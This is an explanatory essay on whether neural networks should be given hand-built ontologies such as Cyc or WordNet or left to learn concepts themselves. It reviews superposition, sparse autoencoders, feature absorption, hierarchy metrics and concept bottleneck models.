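# Hand-coded ontologies and learned concepts as structure for neural network representations

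## The question and the ideas it needs

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. The values that a layer's units produce for an input form a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. For example, a photograph of a dog might become a list of 4,000 numbers, and the later layers use only those numbers to process the photograph.

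The numbers inside a network come without labels. An engineer who wants to know whether the network has detected "dog", or "animal", or something English has no word for, has to infer it. One remedy is to list human concepts in advance and train or wire the network so that particular units represent them. The alternative is to let concepts form from data and name them afterwards. The two approaches differ in the resources they need, in how readable the resulting network is, and perhaps in how well it handles new cases.

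### Why concepts do not sit in single units

In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. Hinton (1986), in a chapter written with James McClelland and David Rumelhart, described the less familiar alternative, a distributed representation, in which each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a lay example with three neurons (another word for units). Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons have only three pairs, so this gains nothing over one neuron per concept, but 10,000 neurons have about 50 million pairs. However, the pattern can be ambiguous when several things are present, because a cat on a chair and a cat beside a loaf of bread both activate all three neurons.

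Real networks show the same sharing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still counts polysemanticity as a pervasive problem in state-of-the-art models.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions (one dimension per unit). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, there can't be a separate neuron for each feature, so features have to share neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training a tiny network to compress five features of differing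 importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The network ended with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, represented as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because features that are active together can produce false readings. A feature's reading is the dot product of the two-dimensional representation with that feature's arrow. If a single feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours on the pentagon have readings of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the two far features have readings of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19,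 while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Only the inactive feature then survives the threshold. A network can tolerate such errors if they hardly ever happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Methods that search for interpretable features can also find such features where there is no superposition. The review attributes superposition to permissive architecture, which designers could constrain. If that is right, a network with a readable layout is at least possible.

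### Ontologies and clamping

An ontology is an explicit list of concepts and the relations between them. For example, an ontology with the concepts organism, animal, plant, dog and oak might state that animals and plants are organisms, dogs are animals, and oaks are plants. These is-a relations form the ontology's is-a hierarchy, which orders the concepts from general to specific. Rules add other facts, such as that every organism eventually dies and that nothing is both an animal and a plant. A program can derive new statements from these relations and rules. It can conclude that dogs die, because dogs are animals and animals are organisms, and that no dog is an oak, because such a thing would be both an animal and a plant.

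Suppose a network had one unit for each of the five concepts. The ontology would then constrain their values. For example, whenever the dog unit is on, the animal and organism units should be on and the plant and oak units off. A named unit is a unit, or a direction in the representation, that training has tied to one concept chosen in advance. A discovered concept is one that the network, or a method for analysing it, learned from data without being given it.

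Clamping means fixing the value of a unit, either during training or at run time. During training, a label supplies the value the unit should have. The target y is 1 for a photograph labelled "dog" and 0 for other photographs, and the training procedure adds a penalty such as (a − y)², where a is the unit's actual value, to the rest of the loss. This ties the unit to the word "dog", but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network uses the unit, because a network could hit every target and still compute its answer from other units. To test whether the network uses the unit, a person can overwrite its value at run time, for example by setting the dog unit to 0 while the network processes a photograph of a dog, and see what happens to the output. Fraser and Wielopolski do both in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They anchor a chosen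 concept at a set place during training, with labels on less than 0.1% of the data, and afterwards suppress or delete it there without having to search for it.

### Cyc

The most ambitious attempt to write an ontology by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at an American research consortium and continued from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, estimated that the project had by then taken a person-century of work and produced about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions. Typical assertions are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Such facts seldom appear in print because writers assume that readers know them.

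Lenat chose to encode knowledge by hand because he thought that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. A program that reads "The box is in the pen" cannot tell which kind of pen is meant without information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens. He expected a million hand-written axioms to give the system enough knowledge to start learning, and that from the mid-1990s it would gather more by reading and machine learning.

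Work on Cyc went on for decades. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), Cycorp's staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If a horse enters a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but with "roof" in place of "head", it refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns do not. The ontologist then generalised this fact as far as it remained true, in this case to "animals have heads". Nearly every assertion in Cyc is true only by default, which leaves room for exceptions. Each assertion also holds within a context; for example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one.

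Cyc can construct arguments from such material. Given that a person sees their daughter take her first step, and half a dozen rules such as "people love their children", it concludes that the person is probably smiling. The chain of steps explains the conclusion. Getting this to run fast was hard. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and around 2013 Lenat's team quietly switched it off. Cyc uses over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners instead.

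By 2023 the knowledge base held tens of millions of assertions, had taken 2,000 person-years to build, and had paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, to answer questions in ordinary English by finding patients for clinical studies and explaining each choice. But Cyc never began to acquire knowledge on its own. Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that staff still checked each axiom by hand before entering it. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that it understood English less well than a chatbot. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, *Cyc*, put the cost at $200 million and found no evidence of general intelligence.

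Cyc failed as a learning machine, but it is harder to judge as an ontology because so few outsiders have been able to try it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that the closed system may have been one reason. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to this style of AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. A public extract, OpenCyc, reached 239,000 concepts and about two million facts in 2012, but these were mostly is-a relations without Cyc's richer rules. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

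### A proposal to read networks with Cyc

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested paying Cycorp to release Cyc as open source. Byrnes wanted to use it in an interface that would link human-readable concepts to the contents of a trained model. This was meant to help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Byrnes did not expect Cyc to lead to human-level AI. Byrnes guessed that the release would cost eight figures in dollars, but called this a wild guess.

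Byrnes gave two reasons for using Cyc rather than plain English for the readable side. First, dictionary words can have dozens of meanings, whereas Cyc has a separate token for each. Second, Cyc's stored facts offer a way to check the links. Once someone has matched items in the model to concepts in Cyc, they can check whether the model is consistent with Cyc's facts about those concepts, such as that air passes through a screen door. Widespread inconsistencies in some area would point to a bad match.

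The second reason explains why size would matter. In the five-concept ontology above, swapping animal with plant and dog with oak leaves every is-a relation and both rules true, so a match that reversed the two branches would pass the check. The swap starts to fail when the ontology also includes facts that distinguish the branches, such as that dogs bark or that oaks grow acorns, provided that the match for barking and acorns is sound. Millions of facts would rule out many more wrong matches, though no number of facts guarantees that only one match fits.

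The writer Gwern replied that Cyc might add little to what people could already extract from language models, and pointed to work from 2021 in which a language model generated common-sense knowledge to train a smaller one. Gwern estimated that buying out Cyc might cost $25 million, which would pay for a lot of work with existing models. Byrnes was happy for a machine to write the knowledge base but did not see how its entries would get unambiguous labels. Someone would have to write hundreds of thousands of labels like "friend-in-the-Quaker-sense". Gwern answered that many kinds of knowledge, including knowledge graphs, can be distilled from models, and that failing to extract something from a model does not show that the model lacks it.

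An early trial gave some support to both arguments. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's formal language. The result looked right at first, but it represented the date as the thing doing the touching. They still thought such drafts might be useful if Cyc repaired them. Language models have improved greatly since then, and Gwern's argument now looks like the stronger of the two on cost.

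Byrnes has moved the same way. In a January 2026 revision, Byrnes no longer favors Cyc in particular and says that people should use machine learning if it can do the job better and cheaper. The goal is still a large, open, human-legible model of the world that would help people make sense of AI systems whose own world-models may run to terabytes and include concepts that no human has thought of. Byrnes rates the project three stars out of five and sees perhaps a 50% chance that future developers would either not use such a resource or gain only slightly more from it than from a mediocre one.

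### The general case on each side

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton drew on four fields. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human understanding of the game, and some 20 years later search combined with self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that could use more computation overtook it. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

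All four cases concern performance, not whether a person could read the winning system, so the lesson mainly counts against the hope that an ontology will make a network generalise better. It still matters for interpretability, because developers are unlikely to keep a readable layout that makes their models worse. How often a readable layout would do that is open to dispute. A commenter on the forum post *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that imposed structure hurts only where it gets in the way of finding the true ontology, and that structure which matched the truth could make a system both more readable and more capable. *Intentional Design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, aims for a middle way in which developers steer what a network learns during training without hard-wiring human preconceptions.

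Lenat and Marcus argue for giving AI explicit knowledge. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including deduction, revising beliefs when exceptions turn up, and explaining an answer down to the source of each fact. They thought language models lacked most of these, partly because writers leave out what everyone knows. ChatGPT, for example, had wrongly answered a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Such errors by 2023 models are weak evidence about later models. The point about auditing doesn't depend on these errors, because a reader can see every premise used in a Cyc argument but can't see the premises behind an answer by looking at a network's weights.

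But that supports using a separate reasoning program. Lenat and Marcus propose five ways to combine Cyc with language models, and in nearly all of them the two exchange sentences or formulas. Cyc might check the model's claims, for example, or supply training text. Only a passing remark about a "semantic feedforward layer" concerns the network's internals. Cyc's record does not settle whether an ontology would make the network itself easier to interpret.

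### The choices a builder faces

A network learns some concept structure from data alone. Researchers can recover part of this structure with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Anyone building a network therefore needs to know how much structure is missing before adding more.

The list of concepts could be a core ontology, meant as a fixed base of general concepts to which others are added, a dictionary-like database, or a list written on request by a language model. The least invasive use of such a list is to describe a trained network without changing its weights. A stronger use is to train units to represent the concepts, as in concept bottleneck models, where every prediction passes through a layer of named units. The builder can use only the concepts' names or also include the relations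 between them, so that "dog" implies "animal".

For language models, the timing of named features also matters. Researchers can add them to a finished model, or from the start of pretraining, alongside discovered concepts, since no list will cover everything a model needs.

The builder then has to check the result. Overwriting a named unit and observing the output shows whether the unit represents the concept it is named after. To test whether the ontology helped the network generalise, the builder can train a second network on a scrambled ontology of the same size and shape. If the second network generalises as well as the first, any benefit did not come from the human concepts.

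## What concept structure a network learns from data alone

Networks learn from data alone much of the category structure that people would write into an ontology, so an imposed ontology has to improve on that baseline. The broad categories are usually present, but they rarely correspond to particular units, and the most popular tool for finding them tends to damage the hierarchy between them.

### Broad categories come first

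Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a simple network learns categories. The network takes an item as input and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer, and each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The training examples include each item's properties but not its category.

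Their illustration uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A version with seven properties is easy to work through by hand:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, breaks this table into patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the properties that vary with it, and its singular value measures its strength. The squared singular values come from counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon and one each with the oak and the rose, so its counts are 3, 2, 1 and 1. Their sum, 7, is the squared singular value of the pattern common to all four items. Subtracting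 the plants' counts instead of adding them gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the contrast between animals and plants. The contrast between canary and salmon gives 3 − 2 = 1, as does the contrast between oak and rose.

Saxe and colleagues proved that the network takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn a pattern with singular value s, where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and ε is the pattern's tiny initial strength. The singular values in the example are √7 ≈ 2.65, √3 ≈ 1.73, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.001, the network learns the common pattern after about 3.0τ, the animal–plant contrast after 4.3τ and the two finer contrasts after 6.9τ. A network without a hidden layer takes τ ln(s/ε), or between 6.9τ and 7.9τ for all four patterns. The order from broad to fine therefore needs a hidden layer as well as hierarchical data.

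Halfway through training, when the network has learned the two broadest patterns but not the finer ones, it treats the canary and the salmon as the same average animal. It predicts "flies" for the salmon with a value of 0.5, although no training example showed a flying salmon. The value falls back to 0 when the network learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

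The same theory predicts which categories a network will miss. Suppose that a category covers K₁ of N₁ items and K₂ of N₂ properties, and that its properties occur with probability p inside the category and q outside it. The network learns the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and disappears into the noise. Small, noisy categories are thus the ones that data alone is least likely to supply.

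The data also does not have to form a tree. The distinction between male and female applies across species, and the network learns it alongside the hierarchy. An is-a hierarchy would cover only part of what such a network learns.

Even when a network's categories match human ones, its individual units may not. Multiplying the first set of weights by a rotation R and the second by its inverse rotates the hidden layer but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the training data determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. Saxe and colleagues trained networks from different small random weights and got very different units, but nearly identical similarities between items. Each network represents "animal" as a direction in the hidden layer, while any single unit may respond to a mixture of animal, bird and tree.

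### The same pattern in language models

There is evidence that the theory carries over to language models, although they are far more complex than a linear network with one hidden layer. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that networks trained to predict the next word also learn broad semantic categories faster than specific ones. In a simplified collection of children's stories, the two strongest dimensions were enough to pick out verbs, and adding more dimensions divided the words into finer groups.

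*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, 2025) found that is-a relations have a geometric form in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English that orders word meanings from general to specific. The step from a general concept to a narrower one was roughly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. In two dimensions, if "animal" is (1, 0), "bird" might be (1, 1). The step between them is (0, 1), which adds what is specific to birds and leaves the animal part unchanged. An unrelated concept at (0, 1) would not fit this pattern, because the step to it from "animal" is (−1, 1), which removes the animal part.

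Part of the pattern may arise because each concept's vector comes from the words that fall under it, and every bird word is also an animal word. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to statistics about which words appear together. If that is right, a model can learn a rough version of WordNet's hierarchy from ordinary text alone.

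### Why data cannot choose the axes

Finding a hierarchy of directions is easier than finding the right axes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods meant to make each number in a representation follow one underlying factor, such as an object's size, without using labels. They proved that the ambiguity about rotation is quite general.

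Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, that each follows a standard bell curve, and that some process turns each pair of values into an image. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The probability density of a pair depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent and follow standard bell curves. Another process could start from u and v, convert them back to size and brightness, and produce the same images with the same frequencies. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images alone, however many there are, which process produced them. But a representation built on u and v mixes the two concepts, since changing size alone changes both numbers.

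The same problem arises with other distributions. One can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate the factors together, and stretch them back. Locatello and colleagues proved that this kind of scrambling is possible for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method has to make assumptions about it. Labels and ontologies are two ways to supply those assumptions.

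The assumptions in the methods of the time did not help models separate the factors much. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, seven image collections and 50 random seeds, which determine the random numbers that training starts from. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest.

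They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they chose a setting by its score on one image collection and then judged it by a different score on another collection, it did at least as well as a random choice in 54.9% of trials, hardly better than chance. Models that separated the factors better did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples, so tidier concepts may not improve generalisation. This last result is weak evidence, though, because the models were small, the images were toy-like, and few of the models separated the factors well.

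### How sparse autoencoders find features

Assuming that the factors are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images, can settle the choice of axes. Suppose the two factors are "dog" and "oak". An image with only a dog is (1, 0) on the original axes, but on axes rotated by 45 degrees it has two non-zero numbers, each about 0.71 in size. A method that penalizes non-zero numbers will therefore select the original axes.

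A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this preference to a network that someone has already trained. It turns a representation x into feature activations f, and these into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps activations from going negative. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their activations. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

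L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, for example by summing the activations, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Researchers then infer each feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it most, or have a language model write a description and test whether the description predicts when the feature fires.

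These features often match human categories. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched a human-made list of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories to SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in early layers and formed clearer groups in deeper ones. But the matching relied on machine-written descriptions, and a search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. The paper also gives few examples.

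### Splitting and absorption

The person who trains an SAE chooses how many features it has, and the concepts change with that number. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so "math" might be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L" in *A is for Absorption*. Splits like this do little harm, because both features are easy to recognise.

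Larger SAEs also often combine several concepts into one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one, which the sparsity penalty rewards. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also added features from large SAEs to small ones and found that some contributed information the small SAE had missed entirely.

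Absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses the general one that should also be active, is more serious for anyone who wants a hierarchy. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When that component was removed, the "short" feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter, so the narrow feature had been supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one.

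Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the penalty is the sum of the activations. Using both features for the word "short" gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same representation with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared in those two but not in the others.

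An is-a relation is this kind of dependence, so SAEs are prone to distort the hierarchies that networks readily learn. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser SAEs. An inactive general feature, such as one for "deception", therefore does not show that the concept is absent.

### Different seeds and random baselines

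Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another run. SAEs that used the older penalty on the sum of activations shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs.

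The disagreement may be less damaging than it looks from these percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as they did stable features.

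The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the representation from run to run. Different seeds seem to produce different axes for that region because the rotation ambiguity remains where sparsity doesn't resolve it. A person could fix those axes by convention without contradicting the data, but there may be little to gain from naming the unstable features, since they have so little effect.

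Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the usual tests can distinguish real features from arbitrary ones. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, in 100 dimensions. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%.

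They then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted versions did about as well on feature interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

However, "close to random" overstates how random the directions were. The rule allowed each direction to move by up to 37 degrees, so training could determine as much as 36% of its squared length. When the directions were completely frozen, explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and fact editing got clearly worse, so SAEs do learn something from the data. The result undermines the habit of treating a good interpretability score as proof that the features are the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a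 criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

### Do the discovered concepts form a hierarchy?

Most of this work looks at features one by one. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* whether the features form a usable hierarchy of general "parents" and specific "children". Their running example is "tennis" as the parent of "tennis racket". They drew seven requirements from older research on taxonomies and recent work on SAEs, and devised a score for each.

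| Requirement | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature matches a concept people understand | How alike the images are that activate the feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" belong together | How alike the children's typical images are |
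| Activation implication | If "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as active as "tennis racket" | How often this holds when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | An active "tennis" usually comes with an active child | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its children do | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

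Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on the internal representations of three models that process images: CLIP, which learned from images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,100 features. The types were:

- TopK, the plain version, which keeps the 64 most active features.
- ArchMSAE, which has to reconstruct the input with small subsets of its features as well as with the full set.
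- ActMSAE, which has to reconstruct the input with few active features as well as with many.
- EWG-SAE, which penalises activity more in some groups of features than in others.
- MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over.
- H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

Only the H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, and removed noisy and redundant links. The 90% threshold almost guarantees high scores for activation implication. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the hierarchies on 500,000 images and scored them on another 500,000. For Gemma-4, they scored on 70,000 images, each split into 280 patches.

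Even with the plain TopK SAE, about a third of the features learned on CLIP fit into a hierarchy, and these scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. But the hierarchies were shallow. With TopK, only about 80 of the roughly 2,100 placed features were at the third level or deeper. ActMSAE was the only type to produce deeper hierarchies, with about 1,150 of 3,340 features at those levels, and even there features became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels. The MP-SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because its features rarely fire together. The main trends were similar for all three image models, which suggests that these limits come more from how SAEs are trained than from the representations themselves.

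The H-SAE is the most instructive case for anyone who plans to impose an ontology, because its built-in hierarchy did not produce a hierarchy of meaning. Its parent and child features fired together consistently, as its design ensures, but it scored close to zero on abstractness, where random pairs would score 0.5. The children were generally no more specific than their parents, and many features had no clear meaning.

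Absorption also has a milder form. In the hard form that Chanin and colleagues described, the general feature switches off, whereas in what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, both features stay on but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, a strong "tennis racket" activation would come with a weak "tennis" activation, even though the evidence for tennis should be at least as strong. The cause is probably the same as in hard absorption. If the direction for "tennis racket" already contains part of the "tennis" direction, a strong "tennis racket" activation leaves less for the "tennis" feature to contribute. ArchMSAE and ActMSAE reduced hard absorption, but they and the H-SAE still showed soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without that consistency.

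Some of the discovered hierarchies would look odd in any ontology. One "birds" feature from CLIP had sensible descendants, including chickens, which divided further into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels, presumably because of their wings. A "pool" feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which have little in common except an English word in CLIP's training captions. Cyc would separate these because it uses a different token for each sense of a word. The hierarchies' scores also rely on image similarity in place of human judgement, and on one method of finding parents, so they can't establish how meaningful the hierarchies are to people.

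Grandien and colleagues propose that future SAEs fix the top levels of the hierarchy in advance and learn the lower levels from data. The benefit is probably narrow. If Saxe and colleagues are right, a network learns broad categories first, so it probably needs little help to learn them. Fixing them would mainly give them stable places and names, and might protect them from absorption. The H-SAE's shape was fixed in advance, but nothing determined what its parents would mean, which suggests that fixing the shape alone is not enough. Someone also has to supply the concepts for the top levels, as in later SAEs with named features.

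## Choosing the list of concepts

The right source for a list of concepts depends mainly on how much the network must cover. For a network that works in one scientific field, experts may already have written a good ontology. For a narrow task, a language model can write a usable list in minutes. A general language model is trained on text about almost everything, and the most serious attempt to cover that range took its list from the training text itself. Machine-made lists include few relations between concepts, so a builder who wants a hierarchy has to get it elsewhere.

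| Source | Cost | Coverage | Ambiguity | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ontology, such as WordNet or Cyc | Decades of work, but already paid for | Wide on everyday things, thin on specialist topics and writing style | Low, with an entry for each word sense | Is-a and others, plus rules in Cyc |
| Expert ontology, such as the Gene Ontology | Years of expert work, but already paid for | Deep in one field, nothing outside it | Low, with written definitions | Is-a, part-of and links specific to the field |
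| Language model, for one task | Minutes to hours | The task only, and different on each run | Higher, with short phrases and no definitions | Usually none |
| Training corpus | A large computing job | Whatever the corpus contains | Medium, with short descriptions but overlapping concepts | None until someone adds them |

### Hand-built ontologies

WordNet, which researchers at Princeton University began in the 1980s, groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, one for each meaning. Expert ontologies cover a single field in more detail. The Gene Ontology has roughly 40,000 terms for what gene products do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records, has more than 350,000 concepts, and its entry for viral pneumonia links the disease to the lung as its site and a virus as its cause.

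These resources take little effort to reuse, but training a unit to represent a concept also requires examples labelled with that concept. WordNet and the Gene Ontology have an advantage because existing datasets already use their concepts as labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, takes its categories from WordNet, and biologists have attached Gene Ontology terms to the genes of many species.

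General resources tend to lack the concepts needed for specialised tasks. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to get concepts by looking up an image classifier's class names in ConceptNet, a large public network of common-sense facts. On four image collections, the resulting models came within about 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of models whose concepts came from the language model GPT-3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ConceptNet model reached 2.19% accuracy, compared with 74.31% for the GPT-3 model. ConceptNet had nothing useful on names such as "Groove billed Ani", and looking up the individual words didn't help.

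This failure was due to poor coverage and is not evidence against expert lists. The bird collection comes with 312 expert-chosen attributes, such as a blue wing. An earlier method that used these attributes reached only 59.6%, but it also differed in other ways. A fair test changes only the list. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this by taking an existing method and replacing a language model's list with concepts discovered from image captions.

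### Lists written by a language model

For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 separately for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They made each request twice and pooled the answers, which came to 6,000 short queries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP then scored how well each image matched each phrase, and these scores replaced hand-made labels.

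The raw lists needed cleaning. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and automobile, five filters cut 177 concepts to 142:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Examples | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "4 wheels", because of "four wheels" | 154 |
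| CLIP hardly detects it in the images | 7 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| The trained unit does not follow it closely | 5 | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

Without the filters, the three concepts with the most weight for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing. But the filters also removed "animal" and "vehicle", the general concepts that an is-a hierarchy would start from. They even removed "legs" from a list for pictures of horses and dogs, presumably because CLIP can't detect legs at that resolution. The final list therefore depends on both what the images contain and what CLIP can detect.

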